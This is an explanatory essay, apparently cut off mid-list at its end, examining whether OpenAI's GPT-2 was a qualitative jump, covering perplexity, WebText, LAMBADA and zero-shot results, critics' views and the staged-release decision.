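# Was GPT-2's text a qualitative jump? Zero-shot tasks, realistic samples, scaling trends and memorisation

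## GPT-2 and the case made for it in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and can write by repeatedly choosing from them. The AI laboratory OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. Given an opening sentence or two, GPT-2 could write a page of prose that sometimes passed for human writing. It could also attempt translation, summarising and question answering, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, which helped make the announcement front-page news. Readers disagreed about whether GPT-2 was a break with earlier language models or a larger version of a method the whole field was already using.

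### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, introduce the subject with an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which is "so beautifully ...". Most people expect "blue", "green" or "clear", and nobody expects "refrigerator". A language model puts numbers on such expectations. The probability of a whole passage is then the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

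p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The program uses the same probabilities to write. It picks a word according to them, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the next word, and repeats. OpenAI limited each pick to a short list of the most probable words, a procedure called top-k sampling, which keeps out the many unlikely, odd choices.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training goes through a large body of text, compares each prediction with the word that comes next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

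A model could do well on its own training text simply by storing it. Researchers therefore keep some text from the same source out of training and test the model on that. This is held-out text, and the usual score on it is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts. Suppose the held-out text is "The water is blue", and the model gives the four words, each in its turn, probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplied together these make 1/256. Perplexity turns that fraction over and takes the fourth root, because there are four words, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as a person making an even choice among four words. If it had given "blue" a probability of only 1/64, the product would have been 1/4,096 and the perplexity 8. For a text of N words the rule is:

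perplexity = (1 / p(w₁, …, w_N))^(1/N)

Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A false statement therefore scores better than a true one if its wording is more predictable.

### How OpenAI built GPT-2

GPT-2's direct predecessor was GPT, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). They first trained GPT to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on labelled examples for each task, a step known as fine-tuning. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues dropped fine-tuning in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) and tested what the model could do after the first stage alone. Testing a model on a task without training it further for that task is called zero-shot testing.

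Both models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each piece of text, called a token, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each list with information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to those the network computes to be more relevant. After the last layer, the network converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can process up to 1,024 tokens of text at once, twice GPT's limit.

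Radford and colleagues trained four models of this design on the same data, each two to three times the size of the one before. Strictly, "GPT-2" was their name for the largest model.

| Parameters | Layers | Length of each token's list of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 768 |
| 345 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| 762 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 |

OpenAI's parameter counts for the three smaller models were slightly wrong, and it later corrected them to 124, 355 and 774 million. The smallest model matches GPT in size, and the second smallest matches the largest version of BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in blanks. Because all four models share the same data and design, differences among them come mainly from size.

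The changes from GPT were small. The team moved a rescaling step (layer normalisation) within each layer and added another at the end. They also adjusted the random starting values to suit deeper networks, enlarged the vocabulary and processed more text at each training step. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

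GPT-2 was trained on a new dataset called WebText. Earlier language models had mostly learned from one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. Radford and colleagues wanted more variety, but they found that much of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, was unintelligible. They instead relied on users of the discussion site Reddit to filter pages, collecting every outgoing link that had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. This gave them 45 million links. After they removed duplicates and cleaned the text, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, with no links from after December 2017. They excluded all Wikipedia pages because many standard tests draw on Wikipedia, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret.

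Variety mattered to the team because ordinary web pages contain examples of tasks being done. In one WebText page, a man who hates the word "perfume" says it is somewhat better in French, "parfum". A model that predicts "parfum" there has translated a word. Other pages put a question before its answer, or a long article before its summary. Radford and colleagues conjectured that a large enough model would begin to learn such tasks because doing them improves its next-word predictions.

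### What OpenAI claimed and what it conceded

OpenAI's main claims were that GPT-2 wrote samples of "unprecedented quality", set records on 7 of 8 standard language-modelling datasets without training on any of them, and showed rudimentary reading comprehension, translation, summarising and question answering. On those seven datasets, it beat models that had trained on the same kind of text as the test. It fell short on the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose sentences are in shuffled order, which leaves no long-range structure for a model to exploit. Radford and colleagues also claimed that performance across tasks rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each doubling brought a similar gain.

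OpenAI acknowledged GPT-2's weaknesses in the same two documents. It described the scores on tasks such as translation and summarising as "far from state-of-the-art". Staff had picked the displayed samples by hand, and a good one usually took a few tries. The output could repeat itself, change subject for no reason or describe fires burning under water. Radford and colleagues judged zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice and thought GPT-2 would do no better than chance on many practical tasks. OpenAI later warned, in the notes to its public code repository *gpt-2*, that the models' errors often take more than a quick read to notice.

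OpenAI's researchers wrote that the model "begins" to learn tasks, and they described a promising path and the continuation of an existing trend towards more general methods. They did not call any of this a qualitative jump. People outside the company made the stronger claim. Within days, Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and a former OpenAI intern, made a careful version of it in *OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He discussed the best-known sample, a news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Lowe said he would have been moderately impressed by a model that merely kept the name of the story's lead scientist straight throughout, but he called this story "something else entirely". The blog Slate Star Codex went further and presented GPT-2 as a step towards general intelligence.

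### The argument for a qualitative jump

Put in order, the reasoning behind that reading runs as follows.

1. GPT-2 performs many tasks that nobody trained it to perform.
2. Its text is realistic over a page or more.
3. Both abilities improve steadily as the model grows.
4. Memorisation of the training text does not explain them.
5. Therefore GPT-2 is a step change in what language models can do.

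Most earlier systems did one task, such as translation, and needed thousands or millions of labelled examples to learn it. If one model can attempt several tasks with no labelled examples, it looks like a different kind of system, which makes premise 1 the most important part of the argument. Premise 2 adds evidence that any reader can judge without knowing a benchmark. The trend with model size makes it unlikely that the results are a fluke of one training run, and it suggests that further gains will follow.

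Premise 4 counters the obvious objection that GPT-2 was copying its training data. A program that had stored 8 million web pages and stitched pieces of them together might also produce fluent prose and correct answers. Radford and colleagues checked for copying by counting runs of eight tokens that also occur in WebText. GPT-2's continuations of held-out articles contained fewer such runs than the real continuations did. Lowe thought this was fairly convincing evidence that the model generalises, meaning that it performs correctly on cases absent from its training data.

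### The case against

The sharpest dissent in the week of the announcement came from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, in a post reproduced by Zeus News. He called the results "interesting but not surprising". He argued that GPT-2 was good work and a step forward, but in a direction the entire field was already taking, and that any of dozens of strong laboratories might have produced it within a month or two.

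Work from the previous two years gives Lipton considerable support. The transformer dated from 2017. By 2018 ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and then GPT and BERT had made it routine to train a large model on raw text and reuse it for other tasks. In December 2018 a Google team had applied a transformer to piano music, and Lipton, a musician himself, was surprised by how long the pieces stayed coherent. Radford and colleagues had already tried zero-shot tests in 2018, giving GPT four kinds of task without fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, for instance, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Scores on these tests rose steadily during training, and they suggested that a language model learns tasks because doing so improves its predictions. On this account, OpenAI's additions in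 2019 were size and a better collection of text. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* proposed, as a more fitting headline, that OpenAI had improved a machine-learning model for generating text.

The weak scores strengthen the objection. On the language-modelling datasets, GPT-2 was doing what it was trained to do, so its records there show better prediction but do not necessarily show a new kind of ability. Evidence for that has to come from the other tasks, where by OpenAI's own account the results were mostly poor, or from the quality of its prose, which can mislead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of the approach, granted in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020) that GPT-2's fluency was "a major advance", but he thought the advance was confined to the surface of language. He tested it on sums that a small child can do.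 Asked to continue a sentence in which someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, it gave a total of five.

Lowe accepted that GPT-2 made no algorithmic contribution and wrote that the team was "just scaling up" earlier work. But he argued that finding out how strong a scaled-up model becomes is itself a result, and one that looks obvious only afterwards. He thought that if he had shown a colleague the unicorn story the day before the announcement and said that a machine wrote it, the colleague would not have believed him. He and Lipton therefore agree that the technique was ordinary, but Lipton judges GPT-2 by that technique, while Lowe judges it by its output, which was out of the ordinary.

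Lowe is right that an old method can have new results, but his surprise is weaker evidence of a jump than it seems. He was comparing GPT-2 with a dialogue system whose output he had searched in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and he acknowledged that he might be slightly out of date. Much of the improvement he noticed may have come before GPT-2. Showing a jump at GPT-2 itself would require comparing it with the best models of 2018.

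### The questions behind the premises

Assessing the claim about untrained tasks (premise 1) requires comparing GPT-2's performance with that of both trivial methods and specialised systems. It is also doubtful whether the tasks were really "untrained", since WebText contained demonstrations of them. The claim about realistic text (premise 2) depends on what readers can infer about a model's abilities from prose that reads well, especially when people chose the samples. Sarah Constantin, in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, read the unicorn story closely and found that the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

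Steady improvement with size (premise 3) needs checking task by task, since an average can hide tasks that barely improve. It also fits poorly with the conclusion that GPT-2 was a qualitative jump, because one would expect a smooth trend if GPT-2 only continued earlier progress. For memorisation (premise 4), it matters which kinds of copying the 2019 checks could detect, because a search for shared runs of eight tokens catches verbatim copying but misses paraphrase.

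Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only under some definitions of a step change. A model can let its users do things they clearly couldn't do before, even if its performance falls exactly on the trend set by earlier models.

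## What a qualitative jump could mean

Lipton and Lowe had the same facts about GPT-2 but disagreed, partly because "jump" has at least five meanings in arguments about language models. Each meaning needs its own test.

| Meaning of "jump" | Test |
|---|---|
| A break in a measured trend | The result lies many years ahead of where earlier progress was heading |
| The crossing of a useful threshold | The system is good enough for some named use, and its predecessors were not |
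| A new kind of ability | The system succeeds at something its predecessors did no better than a trivial method |
| A change in practical consequences | People act differently because the system exists |
| Surprise to informed observers | The result exceeds what people who followed the field closely had expected beforehand |

A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, a result exactly on trend can still shock someone who never looked at the trend.

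### Breaks in a measured trend

A break in a trend is the easiest of the five to turn into a number. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years searching the history of technology for sudden advances. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of an advance as the number of years by which it ran ahead of earlier progress:

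years ahead = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. If a quantity tends to grow by a constant percentage, the same calculation applies to its logarithm. AI Impacts calls an advance substantial if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend, and large if it is at least a hundred.

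The group also adopted rules to avoid false alarms. It requires at least two earlier data points, because a single point has no slope. A sudden catch-up after a century of stagnation scores zero, because the group subtracts the elapsed years from the total. For the clearest cases, which it calls robust, a researcher must also judge that the earlier data formed a real trend, because a new point that misses the line means little if the earlier points were scattered.

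Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did a rough calculation of this kind for the board game Go in a 2021 debate (the transcript is credited to Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky). He estimated that earlier Go programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, was about 3,200 points above the 2012 system he started from. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, and Christiano counted it as 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years, just enough to count as substantial by AI Impacts' standard.

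### LAMBADA, scored two ways

The most dramatic number in GPT-2's favour comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Its makers chose passages where a person needs at least 50 tokens of earlier text to get the word right. The best perplexity before 2019 was 99.8, from 2016. Radford and colleagues reported 8.6 for GPT-2, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among fewer than nine words, down from about a hundred. Accuracy, the share of last words the model gets right, improved far less.

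| LAMBADA measure | Earlier record | OpenAI's smallest 2019 model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 99.8 | 35.1 | 8.6 |
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 59.23% | 45.99% | 63.24% |

Perplexity can improve while accuracy doesn't, because accuracy depends only on which word the model ranks first. If the right word's probability rises from 1% to 30% while some other word has 35%, perplexity improves greatly and accuracy stays the same. The smallest model cut the old perplexity record by almost two thirds, but its accuracy was 13 points below the record.

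Even GPT-2's modest gain in accuracy depended on a filter. Without it, GPT-2 got 52.66% of the words right, which is below the old record. Most of its wrong guesses could have continued the sentence but not ended it, so Radford and colleagues excluded stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of", from its answers. This raised accuracy by more than ten points, over twice GPT-2's final margin over the record. The earlier record-holder was also restricted, as it chose only among words that appeared in the passage. That restriction would have hurt GPT-2, because 19% of the answers do not appear there. Compared only with earlier language models, whose best accuracy was 19%, even the unfiltered 52.66% is a very large improvement.

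So the same test shows a huge, large or small jump, depending on the measure and the comparison. Judging whether the fall in perplexity was a break in AI Impacts' sense also requires the earlier rate of progress. The fall from 99.8 to 8.6 is about three and a half halvings. If models had been halving their perplexity on LAMBADA every year, GPT-2 would be about one year ahead, after subtracting the two and a half years since the old record. If a halving had taken five years, GPT-2 would be about 15 years ahead. Radford and colleagues list only one earlier record, and LAMBADA dates from 2016, so their figures are not enough to tell which rate is closer.

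Nor did the whole fall come from making the model bigger. The smallest of OpenAI's four models was the size of the 2018 GPT, and it already scored 35.1. Equal ratios are the natural unit for perplexity, so the comparison belongs on a logarithmic scale:

ln(99.8 / 35.1) ÷ ln(99.8 / 8.6) ≈ 1.04 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 43%

So about 43% of the improvement came without making the model larger than GPT. It reflects everything else that had changed since 2016, including the transformer and the move to WebText. A LAMBADA score for GPT would have helped separate what OpenAI added in 2019 from what the field already had, but Radford and colleagues did not report one.

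LAMBADA was also where GPT-2 improved most on the previous record. It cut the record perplexity by 53% on WikiText-2, by 23% on Penn Treebank and by only 4% on WikiText-103. The first two datasets have only one to two million training tokens, so GPT-2's larger gains there partly reflect how much more training data it had than the earlier record-holders. On WikiText-103 the margin was under one point. Before testing, Radford and colleagues had undone formatting quirks in the datasets, such as detached punctuation, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The correction was reasonable, since such quirks were rare in GPT-2's training data, but because formatting alone can change the score by more than one point, a one-point margin is weak evidence that GPT-2 was better.

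Longer-term data show no sign of a ten-year break either. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses the perplexity of 231 models to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reports an estimate that the transformer was worth almost two years of progress in methods. OpenAI's small changes to that design in 2019 can hardly have been worth more. But this estimate covers only methods, and a company can still get well ahead of the calendar trend without any new method by suddenly spending far more than its rivals.

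### A debate about what to measure

Christiano, who expects AI to become useful by small steps, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects abrupt change, repeatedly discussed whether GPT models broke a trend. In September 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether adding transformers to graphs of prediction error against model size would make the graphs jump. Christiano answered "Not really", though he admitted that he had only one good graph in mind and was partly guessing what others would show. He thought transformers helped significantly, but not hugely compared with the gains already coming from larger models. He also said that transformers arrived before people began testing on the tasks where they help most.

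Yudkowsky took up that last point, saying that a technology that ends up changing the world might at first produce no big jump on existing tasks, then improve much faster on tasks that few people had cared about. The trend test doesn't cover this case, because AI Impacts needs two earlier data points and a task that nobody measured before has none. GPT-2's perplexity could be compared with past results, but there were almost no past results for summarising without training.

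A week later Yudkowsky asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with about a hundred times as many parameters. He wanted to know whether any metric would capture "the sort of qualitative change that lots of people said they felt". Christiano asked to talk about an application instead, and remarked that a hundredfold increase in spending is a lot more money. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had very few applications. He compared it to a self-driving car that is almost worthless because it handles only 99% of road situations. Christiano thought the bigger problem was that GPT-3 was "still really dumb".

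Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether a smooth metric is any guide to the things people notice. Neither named a metric that had jumped. Yudkowsky complained that someone can always look back and find a line that fits whatever happened; "trend lines permit anything", he said. Christiano replied that his Go data came from 2014, before DeepMind's breakthrough, and offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose.

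Christiano has the stronger argument on method, because hindsight can't influence the choice of a metric that was chosen in advance. Perplexity meets that standard for GPT-2, since researchers had tracked it for years. But his reply doesn't settle Yudkowsky's question, because a metric chosen in advance can still be the wrong one. Both men also had GPT-3 in mind, so their exchange is poor evidence about what readers should have concluded in February 2019.

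Their colleague Ajeya Cotra gave more weight to a break in the relation between model size and performance than to a break in the trend over time. This distinction matters for GPT-2 because it had more than ten times GPT's parameters, so it could outperform the trend over time and still perform as expected for its size. Scores did improve fairly regularly with size across OpenAI's four models.

### Thresholds on a smooth curve

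Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex blog, summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He illustrated Yudkowsky's side with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone reports a slightly better benchmark score in a minor journal, but at the same rate of progress, the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society.

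A more modest example works the same way. Say a writer needs ten minutes to write a paragraph and one minute to read a machine's draft. If 5% of drafts are usable, finding one takes twenty minutes on average, which is longer than writing the paragraph. At 9% it still takes about eleven minutes. At 13% it takes under eight, so the machine saves time. Both increases are four percentage points, but only the second gives the writer a reason to use the machine.

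A threshold is therefore specific to a use, and saying that GPT-2 crossed one means little without naming the use. In Yudkowsky's example, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could begin to replace other methods of working out protein shapes, which the first AlphaFold could not do. GPT-2 has no comparable case among the tasks it attempted without task-specific training, and OpenAI itself thought its performance on them was too weak for practical use.

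GPT-2 did better where a person could discard its failures. In August 2019 OpenAI cited Cornell research in which readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones from the New York Times, after a person had periodically picked which samples to show them. DeepTabNine, a tool that suggests the next piece of code to a programmer, also began using GPT-2 that year. A programmer can easily ignore a bad suggestion, so the tool can be useful even if it is often wrong.

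GPT-2 plausibly crossed a threshold for these uses, but nobody gave the 2018 GPT the same trial, so it is hard to say that the earlier model fell short. A smaller version of GPT-2 may also have crossed the threshold already. When OpenAI released the full-size model in November, it noted that readers in a Cornell survey had rated the larger model's text only marginally more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version.

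### A new kind of ability

Whether an ability counts as new in kind depends heavily on how one describes it. If GPT-2's ability is predicting the next word, GPT-2 did nothing that language models had not done for decades. If its ability is writing a news story about unicorns in the Andes, almost anything it wrote was a first. A fair test settles on a task beforehand and checks whether earlier systems could do it better than a trivial method. (Later researchers gave the name "emergent" to abilities that appear only in larger models.)

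The usual candidate for a qualitative jump in GPT-2 is its ability to perform tasks without being trained for them, but Radford and colleagues described their work as joining two existing lines of research. One was the fine-tuning of general models, as with GPT and BERT. In the other, researchers had shown by 2017 that a language model could do a particular task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, with little or no labelled data. McCann and colleagues had also already built a single model for many tasks in 2018. Their model, MQAN, learned ten tasks at once and took its instructions in ordinary words, although it needed labelled examples for all of them.

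GPT had already combined these ideas on a small scale, with its four kinds of zero-shot test. GPT-2 was tested on more tasks, including translation and summarising. That is a large increase in range, which matters to anyone who wants one system for many purposes. But it is hard to call this a new kind of ability when GPT already had it to a lesser degree. An individual task could still be an exception, if GPT failed at it completely and GPT-2 clearly succeeded.

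### The model OpenAI held back

The clearest case for a jump in practical consequences is how OpenAI released the model. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The main worry was scale. Governments were already paying people to write slanted comments online. Lowe pointed out that a good enough text generator would let states expand these campaigns, and let groups without the money to hire thousands of writers run their own. He argued that such campaigns work because people are swayed by how many others seem to hold a view.

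Some researchers suspected that withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. They thought OpenAI knew that "AI is dangerous" makes a better story than "AI improves", and that coverage would bring influence and donations. Lowe noted that OpenAI had given journalists access to GPT-2 and clearly wanted them to write about it. He could not rule out a stunt, but he knew many of the people involved and believed they were worried. Either way, the decision to withhold GPT-2 is evidence of what OpenAI expected or wanted, not a measurement of what the model could do.

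OpenAI then released the models in stages, to give itself and others time to study the effects. The 355-million-parameter model followed in May, the 774-million one in August and the full model in November. Outside partners studied the models in the meantime. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and found it could produce propaganda for each position.

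Other laboratories caught up quickly. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. This fits Lipton's view that many strong teams could have built GPT-2, though copying a published result is easier than being first. Several groups also followed OpenAI in limiting what they released. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their text generator, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its model. By OpenAI's account, nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size.

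In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual instances of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low to rely on alone, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed. The full model was also unavailable for nearly all of the preceding nine months, so the lack of evidence could mean that GPT-2 was not much use to propagandists or that the staged release worked.

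Within months, laboratories began to treat the release of a language model as a decision that might need a risk assessment. GPT-2 was a jump in how laboratories published their work, whether or not the fears about releasing it were justified.

### What surprise is evidence of

Lowe's astonishment at the unicorn story is the best-documented surprise from the week of the announcement. He called the story an incredible result regardless of how many attempts OpenAI had discarded. But he also wanted to know how many prompts the team had tried before choosing which ones to display. The published number of tries per sample did not cover this second layer of selection.

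A result can surprise someone because of the result itself or because of what they expected. How strongly the surprise supports a jump depends on how likely the observer was to be surprised anyway. Suppose an observer last looked closely at such systems two years before and thinks a jump and no jump equally likely. This person might have a 95% chance of being shocked if there had been a jump, and an 80% chance if there had not. Being shocked should then raise their estimate of a jump only from 50% to about 54%. For someone who had read every relevant paper, the chances might be 90% and 20%, and the same shock would raise the estimate from 50% to about 82%. These numbers are invented, but Lowe's comparison with dialogue systems of 2016 puts him nearer to the first observer.

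Researchers may also be too easily surprised. Lowe wrote that advances often seem small to those doing the research, and that little behaves as intended. People whose experiments often fail are likely to expect too little of the next model, and then to be startled by results that simple extrapolation would have predicted.

Lipton, equally well informed, was not surprised by GPT-2, although the coherence of Google's piano music had surprised him two months earlier. We would expect this difference if the larger change had come with the transformer and Lipton had already absorbed it. But his reaction is limited as evidence, because anyone can find a result unsurprising once it has arrived. Yudkowsky raised this problem with Christiano over AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, asking whether he had predicted its success on record, and Christiano went to search his old comments. Lowe's imagined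 colleague and Lipton's reaction both date from after OpenAI's announcement, so a written forecast from 2018 of how well the next OpenAI model would write would be better evidence than either.

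## Performing tasks without training for them

The main argument for a qualitative jump is that GPT-2 performed tasks OpenAI had not trained it to do. OpenAI attributed this ability to examples of such tasks in the training text.

### Writing a task as text

A system built for one task estimates p(output | input). For a translation system, the input might be an English sentence and the output a French one. A system for many tasks must also know which task to do, since a user might want the same sentence translated, shortened or answered. It has to estimate:

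p(output | input, task)

Some earlier designs gave the network separate parts for separate tasks. Radford and colleagues preferred the approach of MQAN, the ten-task model of 2018, which describes the task in words as part of the input. A translation example becomes a single string made of the words "translate to french", the English text and the French text. A reading test becomes an instruction, a document, a question and an answer. The probability of the output, given the input and the task, is then the probability of the end of a string given its beginning, which any language model already computes.

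The strings used to train MQAN had to be assembled from labelled datasets, and Radford and colleagues doubted that this approach could be extended far enough. Learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. When a system is learning how to do tasks in general, each task with its dataset counts as only one example, and the two most ambitious projects had 10 and 17 such examples.

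The web contains such strings in a less tidy form, as in the remark about "parfum". Another page in WebText quotes a Canadian politician's post, "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", and then translates it as "Lie lie and something will always remain." Any information in the parameters about what the French means makes those English words more probable, so training tends to strengthen that information.

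### The shared minimum

Radford and colleagues supported the idea with a short argument about what training minimises. For each token, take −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The sum of these numbers is the loss, and training lowers it. Supervised training on the same strings counts only the tokens of the output:

language-model loss = sum of −ln p(token | earlier tokens) over all tokens

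supervised loss = sum of −ln p(token | earlier tokens) over output tokens only

Every term in the supervised loss also appears in the language-model loss, so the two losses share a global minimum. A model that predicted every token as well as the preceding text allows would also perform the tasks contained in the text as well as possible.

The argument is sound, but no real model is a perfect predictor. Radford and colleagues called their setting "slightly toy" and said the problem was whether training could reach the minimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

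Training can put very little pressure on a model to learn a rare task. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 10,000 is part of a translation of the text just before it, and that learning to translate would cut the loss on each such token by 5. The average loss per token would fall by only 0.0005. A slight improvement in grammar that cut the loss on every token by 0.001 would lower the average by twice as much. A model could therefore come very close to the minimum loss for web text and still translate very badly.

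Web text also differs from a labelled dataset in that its answers are often wrong. If people online tend to follow a certain question with a joke, a perfect predictor gives the joke a high probability. The shared minimum guarantees a good answer only where a good answer is the likely continuation, so the quality of the answer depends heavily on the prompt, the text the tester gives the model to continue.

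### Reading comprehension

GPT-2's best result among the four tasks came on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about documents from seven domains. Some questions, such as "Why?", make sense only if you know the earlier ones. The prompt was the document, the conversation so far and the marker "A:". GPT-2 wrote its answer by always choosing the most probable next token.

CoQA measures answers by F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "old red bicycle" and the model writes "red bicycle", precision is 1 and recall is 2/3:

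F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.8, or 80 out of 100

GPT-2 scored 55, matching or beating three of the four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs written for the purpose. The best trained system, built on BERT, was close to the human score of 89.

The result is impressive for a model with no such training, but Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often relied on simple shortcuts. For example, it would answer a "who" question with a name from the document, which is right about half the time if the document has two names. They did not report how a program using only such shortcuts would score, so it is hard to say how much of the 55 required any understanding of the question.

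### Summarising

To get summaries, the team prompted GPT-2 with a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people online often put before a summary. GPT-2 then wrote 100 tokens, choosing each one from the two most probable, and the team kept the first three sentences.

The measure was ROUGE, which compares a summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words they share. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. The average is the mean of all three scores.

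| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialised system | 41.22 | 18.68 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 31.55 |
| Older neural network trained for the task | 31.33 | 11.81 | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences of the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 21.58 | 4.03 | 15.03 |

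At summarising news articles, GPT-2 scored less than half a point higher on average than three random sentences from the article, and it scored lower on matching pairs of words. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-2, because random sentences reuse the journalist's wording, while GPT-2 writes its own sentences and gets no credit for synonyms. But its summaries also had plainer faults. They often focused on the latter part of the article or got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

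The score fell by 6.4 points when the team left out the cue. A few characters at the end of a long article therefore changed what GPT-2 did next, as one would expect if words can select a task. The fall is weaker evidence of skill at summarising, because a cue that merely kept the text on the article's subject would also increase the number of shared words.

### Translation

To test translation, the team gave GPT-2 several example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new sentence and an equals sign. They took the next sentence GPT-2 wrote as its translation. Translations are usually scored with BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's runs of one to four words also appear in a human translation, with a penalty if the result is too short. A perfect match scores 100.

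GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list that earlier researchers had built without any translated text. It scored 11.5 translating French into English. This beat several early systems that had learned from separate collections of French and English, with no paired sentences, but the best system of that kind had reached 33.5. GPT-2 did better translating into English because it was trained to write English, so even limited knowledge of French could help it considerably.

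Even the score of 11.5 surprised the team, because they had filtered non-English pages out of WebText. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, perhaps the length of twenty novels. Earlier systems trained without paired sentences usually had about 500 times as much.

### Factual questions

The last test used Natural Questions, a Google dataset of questions that people had typed into Google's search engine. The prompt again contained examples, which were questions paired with short answers. GPT-2 had no documents to consult, so its answers had to come from its parameters. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

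GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions correctly. A program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question (who, what, where and so on) gets 1.0%, and OpenAI's smallest 2019 model did no better. Systems that search for a relevant document and extract the answer from it got 30 to 50%, partly because they could look things up. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions from memory and got 14 right.

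The probability GPT-2 assigned to an answer helped predict whether the answer was correct. On the 1% of questions where this probability was highest, 63.1% of its answers were correct, compared with about 3.5% on the other 99%. That 1% supplied about 15% of all its correct answers.

Radford and colleagues marked 22 of GPT-2's 30 most confident answers correct, including Charles Darwin for the origin of species and Tesco for Britain's largest supermarket chain. Asked which state forms Montana's western boundary, GPT-2 answered "Montana". Asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, it named Janet Yellen, who had held the post. Both answers are of the right general type and closely associated with words in the question, but neither answers it. An association between Darwin and the origin of species would also be enough to get that question right. GPT-2 had clearly stored some well-known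 facts, but the test shows little beyond that.

### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

OpenAI called all of these results zero-shot. The word can refer to at least three conditions:

- nobody trains the model further for the task;
- the prompt contains no worked examples;
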